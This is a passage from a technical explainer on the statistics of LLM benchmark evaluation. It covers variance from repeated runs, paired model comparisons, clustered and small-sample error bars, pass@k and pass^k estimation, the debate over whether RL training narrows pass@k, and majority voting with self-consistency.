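With unlimited runs on a fixed set of questions, the variance for generalized accuracy falls from (b + w)/n to b/n. The ratio of the first to the second is 1 + w/b, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34 in their data, so even unlimited runs would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, whose interval could narrow by at most 23%.

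The ceiling is low partly because the results on most problems never changed between runs. Zhou and colleagues also used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and they warn that their figures apply only to that setup. Zhang and colleagues' results imply a much higher ceiling for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR. With one answer to each of its 756 questions, a score of 29.0% has a standard error of 1.65 points. Using 50 answers per question reduced the error by 39%, to 1.00 point.

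Even where repetition helps this much, asking a new question helps more if new questions are free. Suppose the budget allows M answers in total, so that n = M/K. The variance is then (Kb + w)/M. This is smallest at K = 1 whenever b is above zero, however large w is. Ning and colleagues measured the difference by dividing about 34 million tokens in three ways:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (points) |
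|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

New questions usually cost money, because someone has to write them and check the answers. If each question costs q and each answer costs a, the total cost is n(q + Ka). Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs is then:

K = √(wq / ba)

For the typical values in their data, the best number of runs is about 0.53 × √(q/a), where q is the cost of a question and a is the cost of an answer. Repeating questions becomes worthwhile once a question costs more than about 3.5 answers, and five runs are best when it costs about 88. A large error in this cost ratio widens the interval only a little. If questions cost ten times as much as the evaluator assumed, five runs give an interval 1.3% wider than the best choice would, and if they cost a tenth as much, 9% wider. Agents often spend a long time on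 each attempt, which raises the cost of an answer and favours fewer runs.

Someone using an existing benchmark already has the questions and should normally use them all before repeating any. After that, testing other sources of variation may be a better use of money than repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies this reasoning to 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper recommends spending first on the remaining questions and then on different wordings of them.

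On agent leaderboards, a model's score also depends on its scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and measured reliability as the share of variance in scores, from 0 to 1, that comes from lasting differences between the items being ranked. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Some models do better with one scaffold than another, and the resulting variance shrinks only as the number of scaffolds grows. Where this variance was the main source of uncertainty, infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

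### Comparing two models on the same questions

Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and tested whether they could distinguish each one from the next. Even after five runs, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level. The largest gap among those 12 pairs was 5.5 points, while the other three pairs had gaps of 6.9 to 8.3 points.

These tests were paired, so they compared the models question by question. If two models answer separate samples of questions, one may do better because its questions were easier. If both answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question and average the differences. A hard question lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels. Random variation in the answers doesn't cancel, because each model's answers vary independently.

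If the two models, X and Y, have success rates p_X and p_Y on a question and answer it K times each, then:

variance of the difference = (variance of p_X − p_Y across questions + w_X/K + w_Y/K) / n

Suppose both models have the same b and w, and their success rates correlate at r across questions. The first term is then 2b(1 − r), and the other two add up to 2w/K. If r is 0.8, pairing removes 80% of the between-question variance but none of the within-question variance.

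Wang measured both parts of the variance for a very large number of model pairs and found that the within-question part was usually larger. The following figures are for typical pairs that score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. "Averaging" means taking the mean of many answers to each question.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
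|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

A simple model of question difficulty explains these figures. Wang found that success rates often follow a beta distribution in which the variance between questions, b, equals the variance within them, w. At a score of 50%, each is 0.125, so the unpaired comparison has a variance of 4 × 0.125/164 and a standard error of 5.5 points. Averaging removes both models' w, and pairing removes nearly all of both models' b if the same questions are hard for both. Either step alone halves the variance and reduces the standard error to 3.9 points. After both steps, the only variance left comes from differences in which questions are hard for each model. As a rule of thumb, a paired difference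 with one answer per question has about the same standard error as a single model's score.

The gain was larger in some other tests. On MATH500, the standard error from differences between questions was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model. One paired comparison of those runs gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance. After Wang averaged each run's results over five consecutive training checkpoints, the difference was 3.5 standard errors.

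Zhou and colleagues' low ceiling is compatible with Wang's result because the ceiling applies to a single model's score, which includes all the variation in question difficulty. In their data, w was typically about 0.34 times b. In a paired comparison the ratio becomes 0.34/(1 − r), so within-question variance is the larger part once the correlation exceeds 0.66. Models of similar ability could plausibly be that correlated because their training is similar. Wang also found that within-question variance tends to dominate at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, which are higher than the setting Zhou and colleagues used.

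More averaging doesn't make a difference more important. With enough answers, an evaluator could show that a model with a 61% success rate on every question is better than one with 60%, and few users would notice. It therefore helps to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, d, before the evaluation starts. Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect it 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level:

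n = 7.85 × (variance of p_X − p_Y + w_X/K + w_Y/K) / d²

In Miller's example, each model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator can read the rates from token probabilities, so w is zero. The paper uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference and calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. But its formula gives a variance of 1/12, which reduces the number to 727.

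### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume that the evaluator chose the questions independently. Many benchmarks instead contain clusters, which are groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. If a model misunderstands the passage, it may get all of them wrong. Repeated answers to one question are also a cluster, so pooling them as if they were independent gives the wrong error bar.

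Clustered standard errors account for correlation between marks in the same cluster. For each cluster, the evaluator adds up the differences between its marks and the overall average, then squares the total. The sum of these squares over all clusters, divided by n², is the variance of the score, where n is the total number of marks. Marks that rise and fall together produce larger squares because their differences add up, whereas those of unrelated marks tend to cancel. To compare two models, the evaluator applies the same calculation to the gap between their marks on each question.

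Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

Saving money by drawing questions from fewer sources can make a score less precise. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true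 score only 51% of the time.

The source of the questions matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, where groups of tasks come from the same software project. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu estimates that those 40 tasks gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters, because a few sources are not enough to estimate how much sources differ. Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole clusters. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects, and never with one project. The evaluator can instead use other questions or earlier systems to estimate ρ, the correlation between marks on problems from the same source, and multiply the width of the ordinary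 interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems from each source. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

The choice of cluster also depends on the claim. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) treats whole academic subjects as the sampled units when it extends a ranking to subjects outside the benchmark.

### Small benchmarks and hierarchical models

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score assumes that the score approximately follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for averages of many independent results, but the approximation can fail badly on a small benchmark. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, although no score can exceed 100%.

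Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This modest shortfall disappears as the number of questions grows, but better methods are just as easy to use. One is the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy instead of from the score. It gives 84% to 100% for 20 right answers out of 20, and 76% to 99% for 19.

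A Bayesian interval performs similarly. The evaluator starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates using the marks. The result is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number right and 1 + the number wrong. For 20 out of 20, its central 95% runs from 84% to 99.9%. Both methods assume independent marks, so an evaluator with five runs can't just pool all the answers. Zhou and colleagues' pooled intervals were Wilson intervals and were still wrong by a factor of two.

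A hierarchical model can handle both small samples and related answers. In Bowyer and colleagues' version, each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the tested model's overall accuracy. The method uses the marks to estimate both that accuracy and how much the clusters differ. In their simulations, it was the only method that gave correct coverage for clustered questions at every sample size. The same structure suits repeated runs if each question is treated as a cluster of answers.

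NIST uses generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the capability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question from all the results together. When the method's assumptions held, it gave average scores similar to those from simpler methods, but narrower error bars for generalized accuracy. The difficulty estimates can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they had little relation to the question writers' difficulty labels. That could mean that different questions are hard for models and for people, or that the labels are wrong.

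Sharing information between questions helps most when there are few attempts at each one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses ten attempts per task to estimate the chance that a model would succeed 60 times out of 60. Calculating this from each task's raw success rate gave an average error of 12.0 points. Estimating a shared distribution of success rates first reduced the error to 4.9 points. But when there were at least as many attempts as the measure required, the raw rates were more accurate on two of the three datasets.

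### Planning from a pilot

Two or three runs give a first estimate of both variances. The evaluator estimates w from each question's marks, then calculates the variance of the question averages and subtracts w/K to get b. Without the subtraction, random variation in the answers is counted as a difference in difficulty between questions. To compare two models, the evaluator takes the variance of the differences between their question averages and subtracts each model's w/K. When Wang left out this correction with five answers per question on MATH500, the estimate was off by about 70%, and adding more questions didn't help.

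In the first section's example, two runs of 100 questions gave w = 0.10 and b = 0.11. Suppose a second model has the same variances and its success rates have a correlation of 0.8 with the first model's. The standard errors, in points, are then:

| Runs of 100 questions | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy | Paired difference, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
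| 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator can use the rest of the budget for more runs until the error bar is small enough. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator has little reason to add runs beyond the pilot if more questions are available. One run of 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points, slightly lower than that of unlimited runs of 100 questions. A comparison benefits from several more runs, though the gain from increasing five runs to ten is small.

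A pilot this small gives only a rough guide. Zhou and colleagues found that the 95% interval for the variance ceiling was typically 0.54 wide after two runs and 0.39 after three, for a ceiling of about 1.34. This precision is often enough to decide whether more runs are worthwhile, but not to calculate their exact benefit. Agents may need a larger pilot. Ning and colleagues attributed 70% of the variance to differences between questions when they ran two searches on each of 48 questions, but only 32% when they ran five searches on each of the same questions.

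The effect of adding questions was easier to predict. Ning and colleagues took the standard error from an earlier test of 96 questions and assumed it would shrink in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. Their forecasts were within 3.5% of the standard errors they later measured.

The same estimates show whether the planned comparison is possible. With the variances in the table, the smallest difference that 100 questions can detect 80% of the time is 5.9 points, even with unlimited runs. Detecting a 5-point difference that often would take about 770 questions with one run, or about 264 with five. The five-run plan saves roughly 500 questions but requires about 550 more answers from each model, so the choice depends on how much each question and each answer costs.

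## Scoring several attempts by the average, by one success or by all successes

An evaluator who has asked each question several times can turn the marks into a score in more than one way. The simplest is to average all the marks, which estimates the same accuracy as a single run but with a smaller error bar. Two other measures look at k attempts at the same question together. pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all of them are. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one question:

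pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The benchmark's score is the average over its questions. Each measure suits a different use. The average describes a typical query, where a user asks once and takes the answer. pass@k describes a search with a reliable checker, as when a programmer generates 100 versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests, and it also suits an attacker who can keep trying. pass^k describes work that an agent repeats without supervision, such as handling the same kind of refund request for many customers. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

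Models A and B from the first section both average 70%. A has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, while B always gets the same 70 out of 100 right.

| Attempts (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 16.8% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2.8% | 70% | 70% |

The two models have the same expected single-run score, but A is much better for a search and much worse for repeated work. At k = 2, the gap between the one-success and all-successes scores is 2p(1 − p), which is also the expected share of marks that change between two runs. For A, that is 91 − 49 = 42 points.

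A and B are the extreme cases for an average of 70%. Any other model with that average has a pass@5 between 70% and 99.8% and a pass^5 between 16.8% and 70%, so an evaluator can't calculate either measure from the average alone. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the evaluator has to calculate the measure for each question and then average the results.

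B's advantage in repeated work also depends on the same tasks recurring. If an agent instead receives five different tasks drawn at random from a large pool, either kind of model has a 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, chance of completing all five. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend considering both pass@k, as an optimistic bound on an agent's performance, and pass^k, as a pessimistic bound.

### Origins in code generation and customer service

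Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to score programs that a model had written from pseudocode. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made the metric widely known. The paper introduced OpenAI's Codex model and the HumanEval programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

Chen and colleagues also showed that much of that gain depends on using the tests to choose a sample. Codex-S, a version with further training, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, and at least one of 100 samples passed the tests on 77.5%. Choosing the sample with the highest average token probability, without running the tests, solved 44.5%. The paper describes pass@k as letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best sample. A user without such an oracle needs another rule, such as taking the most common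 answer, which maj@k measures.

The best temperature also depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a large set of samples is more likely to include one that works if the samples are more varied. A developer who tunes the temperature for one measure may therefore lower the score on the other.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Agents talk to simulated users and change database records, for example to issue refunds or cancel bookings. A second attempt can't easily undo a wrong refund, so the chance of succeeding every time matters more there than the chance of succeeding at least once.

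### Estimating both measures from n samples

Chen and colleagues warn that estimates of pass@k can vary a lot when an evaluator samples exactly k answers per problem and checks whether any is correct. They instead sampled 200 answers per problem and used them all to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

Suppose c of n answers to a question are correct. The evaluator considers every group of k answers that could be chosen from the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A group has no correct answer only if all its members come from the n − c wrong ones, which is true of C(n − c, k) groups. Similarly, C(c, k) groups contain only correct answers. This gives the estimates:

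pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If three of five answers are correct, for example, nine of the ten possible pairs contain at least one correct answer, so the estimate for pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs contain only correct answers, so the estimate for pass^2 is 30%.

These estimates are unbiased, meaning they equal the true value on average over many evaluations. Each group has k independent attempts, so the chance that all of them are wrong is exactly (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap, but that doesn't affect the expected value of their average.

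It is tempting to put the observed success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead. A small case shows why this is biased. Suppose p is one half and the evaluator uses two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75:

| Correct out of 2 | Probability | Using c/n | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

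The error comes from the middle row. The pair contains a correct answer, but the shortcut includes the chance of drawing the wrong answer twice. Milletarì and Kundu point out that reusing an old attempt isn't equivalent to making a new one. For pass^2 the shortcut errs in the other direction, averaging 0.375 when the true value is 0.25, and both errors make the model look steadier than it is.

The unbiased formulas work only when k is no larger than n, and they are imprecise when k is close to n. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the pass^k estimate for one question:

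variance = Σ [C(k, r) C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), summed over r from 1 to k

The fraction is the probability that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r answers. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k. For model A on 100 questions, the formula gives a standard error for pass^5 of 3.7 points with five runs and 1.3 points with twenty. These figures apply to the fixed questions. For new questions, the evaluator can calculate the standard error from the per-question estimates, as for an ordinary average.

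If none of the sampled answers to a question are correct, the estimates of pass@k and its standard error are both zero, but this doesn't prove that the model could never solve it.

The formula also gives meaningless scores if n counts something other than attempts. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe implementations that count the unit tests for one program as separate attempts. A program that passes four of its ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes two of five gets 100%, although both programs failed. In their simulation of three agents, this mistake produced scores of 96% to 98% when the correct scores were 0% to 12%. They call the corrected score reliability@k, which is misleading because it is still pass@k and requires only one success.

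### Thresholds between one success and all

Many uses fall between needing one success and needing a perfect record. G-Pass@k, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the probability that at least a chosen fraction τ of k attempts are correct. The evaluator estimates it by counting the groups of k answers that reach the threshold:

G-Pass@k at τ ≈ Σ C(c, j) C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over every whole number j from τk to k

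This probability is pass@k when one correct answer is enough and pass^k when all k must be correct (τ = 1). With k = 5, model A has an 83.7% chance of giving at least three correct answers, 52.8% of giving at least four and 16.8% of giving all five. Model B has a 70% chance at every threshold. A therefore ranks above B if three correct answers out of five are enough, but below B if the user needs four.

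*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), a different paper with the same main title, proposes a simpler measure called Cover@τ, the share of questions whose success rate is at least τ. A covers every question when τ is at most 0.7 and none when τ is higher, while B covers 70% of questions at any τ above zero.

They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. As k grows, the weight shifts to lower thresholds, and at k = 100 about 95% of it falls on thresholds below 3%. A high pass@100 therefore shows that a model solves many of the questions at least occasionally, but gives almost no information about how often it solves each one.

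### A Bayesian version of the average

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing pass@k when ranking models. Its method starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, as the Bayesian interval in the previous section does, but applies this assumption to each question separately. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of n, its estimated success rate on that question is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so ten out of ten gives 92% instead of 100%. The model's score is the average of these estimates. The method also gives an interval for the score and can handle partial credit.

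With right-or-wrong marks, this score always ranks models in the same order as the plain average, so the choice for ranking is between the average and pass@k. Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on four sets of competition mathematics problems and measured how many runs each method needed before its ranking settled into the order given by all 80. On HMMT'25, their score needed about 44 runs and pass@k about 70. On BrUMO'25, the figures were 27 and 49. On the two AIME tests, the pass@k ranking often didn't settle at all.

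The comparison favours the average because the reference order ranked the models by their averages. It shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to find the model with the highest average, but some users want to know something other than the average. For example, A and B would tie on the average after any number of runs, but a programmer with good tests should still choose A.

The uniform starting assumption also has a large effect when runs are few. A model that scores 90% in a single run gets an estimate of 63%. On 30 questions, the approximate 95% interval would be 55% to 72%, well below the observed score. The assumption treats every success rate as equally likely for each question, which implies an average near 50%, and one run is too little evidence to overcome that.

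### Whether consistency has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

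Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and how well agents predict their own success. Outcome consistency, which is whether an agent repeatedly succeeds or repeatedly fails at the same task, remained low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order.

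Outcome consistency is as high for steady failure as for steady success, so a model whose success rate on every task rose from 10% to 90% would score 0.64 both times, while its pass^5 would rise from 0.001% to 59%. Agents could therefore have become more dependable despite the flat trend in consistency. Still, the trend shows that rising accuracy hasn't made outcomes much more predictable, and Rabanser and colleagues note that pass@k and pass^k remain far apart as a result.

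Five runs also make the agents look steadier than they are. The consistency formula uses observed success rates without the correction from the first section, so a measured score of 0.60 corresponds to a true score of about 0.50. This affects every model in the study in the same way, so it shouldn't explain the trend. Rabanser and colleagues have corrected a mistake in an earlier version's consistency calculation, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable.

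### What pass@k measures when k is large

Some researchers use pass@k with k in the hundreds to find out what a model can do at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training uses a program to check the model's answers and makes answers that pass more likely. The trained versions did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

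In another experiment by Yue and colleagues, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. They conclude that this training helps a model find solutions it could already produce but doesn't teach it new ones. In the earlier example, that would move a model from A's pattern towards B's. A model trained instead on a stronger model's written solutions (distillation) stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

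Dragoi and colleagues object that large k rewards guessing. On one set of probability problems, the test answers took only 30 different values, and a base model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. Picking among 30 values at random would give a pass@100 of 97%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%. On problems unlike the training set, the base model solved only 1.1% of them in at least 80% of its attempts, while a version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, solved 12.0% that reliably.

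To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME'24, leaving out one unclear case. They found the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. Guessing therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the AIME sample is tiny.

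In reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every k up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning. With so many attempts, even a rare mistake by the judge can credit a model with a problem it didn't solve. To reduce this risk, the study also reports a strict version in which several checks of the same solution must all agree.

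Other evidence suggests that the crossover depends on the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a crossover on AIME for a model with 7 billion parameters but not for one with 32 billion. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Milletarì and Kundu found a milder version of this pattern in agents that carry out business tasks. Training raised a Qwen model's average success by 4 to 15 points in five scenarios, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant at k = 5 and had almost disappeared at k = 20.

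### Which crossovers are real

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether the published crossovers could be due to chance. Separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross, because estimates for neighbouring values of k use the same answers and so rise and fall together. Yang therefore calculated a confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the two models, and counted a crossover only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

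Only one of nine public models met this standard at the usual limits on answer length, and only narrowly. It no longer met the standard after a correction for testing several models. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. But these tests could easily miss a small crossover. In simulations for one of the models, the test had only a 21% chance of detecting that the model fell behind.

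Answer length mattered a great deal, because a model that runs out of tokens before finishing gets no credit. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, DeepScaleR-1.5B, and the curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but possibly by chance. At 32,000 the crossover was statistically supported.

Yang then ran a cleaner test, with 1,060 competition problems that were absent from DeepScaleR's training data, a 32,000-token limit and 128 answers to each problem. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, but only slightly:

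| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Where it fell behind (95% interval for k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | 12 to 63 |

The evidence did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. The ProRL result fits poorly with the argument that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead, which *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) attributes to Liu and colleagues.

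The losses came from a small minority of problems. Training improved Yang's models on hard problems on average, but the trained models never solved 2% to 3% of the problems that their base models could sometimes solve. On those problems, a trained model nearly always finished its answer and kept reaching the same wrong result. ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. More attempts can make up for a low success rate but not for a rate of zero, so a few such problems can outweigh much larger gains elsewhere once k is high enough.

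Training can also make new problems solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, although losses on other problems increasingly offset the gain. Part of that gain could be chance. A problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and another 256 attempts would then solve it 23% of the time without any training. A second experiment in the same study gives stronger evidence, because training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

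Outside help may avoid the trade-off. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, since in both cases the model learned from solutions it hadn't produced.

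## Scoring by majority vote, and self-consistency

When there is no reliable checker, the simplest way to choose between several answers to one question is to take the most common one. maj@k is the probability that the most common of k answers is correct.

Self-consistency applies the same rule to answers that a model reasons out in writing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the procedure, which has four steps:

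1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Wang and colleagues did this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.
2. Sample several responses to the same prompt at a temperature above zero. They took 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning. For arithmetic, their software took the first number after "The answer is".
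4. Count the answers and return the most common one.

The method relies on correct solutions agreeing more often than incorrect ones do. Several valid solutions to a word problem may all arrive at $18, while different mistakes tend to lead to different numbers.

The gains originally reported were large. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% at temperature zero and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. An OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. But UL2-20B, the weakest model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Each gain required about 40 times as much generated text.

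### When a vote helps

Suppose a model always makes the same mistake when it gets a question wrong, so that only two answers compete. A vote over five attempts then succeeds if at least three are correct:

maj@5 = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

Under a majority vote over five answers, the score of Model A, which has a 70% success rate on every question, rises to 83.7%. The score of a model with a 40% success rate on every question falls to 31.7%. Model B's score stays at 70%, because its five answers to a question are either all right or all wrong.

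With two competing answers, a majority vote over many samples is almost always right if the model is right more than half the time, and almost always wrong if it is right less than half the time. *Odds Law* (2026) identifies this as Condorcet's jury theorem. More generally, as samples are added, the share of votes for each answer approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) uses this to show that, with enough samples, the vote returns the model's most probable answer. Voting therefore corrects scattered errors, but if the most probable answer is wrong, adding more samples will not correct it.

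A benchmark usually contains both kinds of question, so its voted score can rise and then fall as the number of attempts grows. Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.7, half have 0.4, and each has a single competing wrong answer:

| Attempts (k) | Questions with p = 0.7 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
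| 25 | 98.3% | 15.4% | 56.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of majority voting on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, using 64 samples per question from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. The average score still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the models already had low accuracy on many of the questions that voting made worse. A question that a model answers correctly 10% of the time can lose at most 10 percentage points, while one that it answers correctly half the time can gain up to 50.

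Voting can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) compared the vote with the single answer a model gives at temperature zero, in 12 experiments with small models on mathematics. The vote was wrong where the single answer was right on 3% to 10.5% of questions. In one experiment, voting lost more correct answers than it gained.

### Winning with less than half the votes

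The threshold of one half applies only when the wrong votes all go to one answer. If they are split, a correct answer can win with fewer. For a success rate of 40%:

| Wrong answers | maj@5 | maj@k with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 31.7% | 0% |
| Three, equally likely | 50.9% | 100% |
| All different | 71.5% | 100% |

In the last row, two correct answers out of five are enough to win the vote, and a single correct answer ties with the four wrong ones and wins a fifth of the time. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of its strongest competitor.

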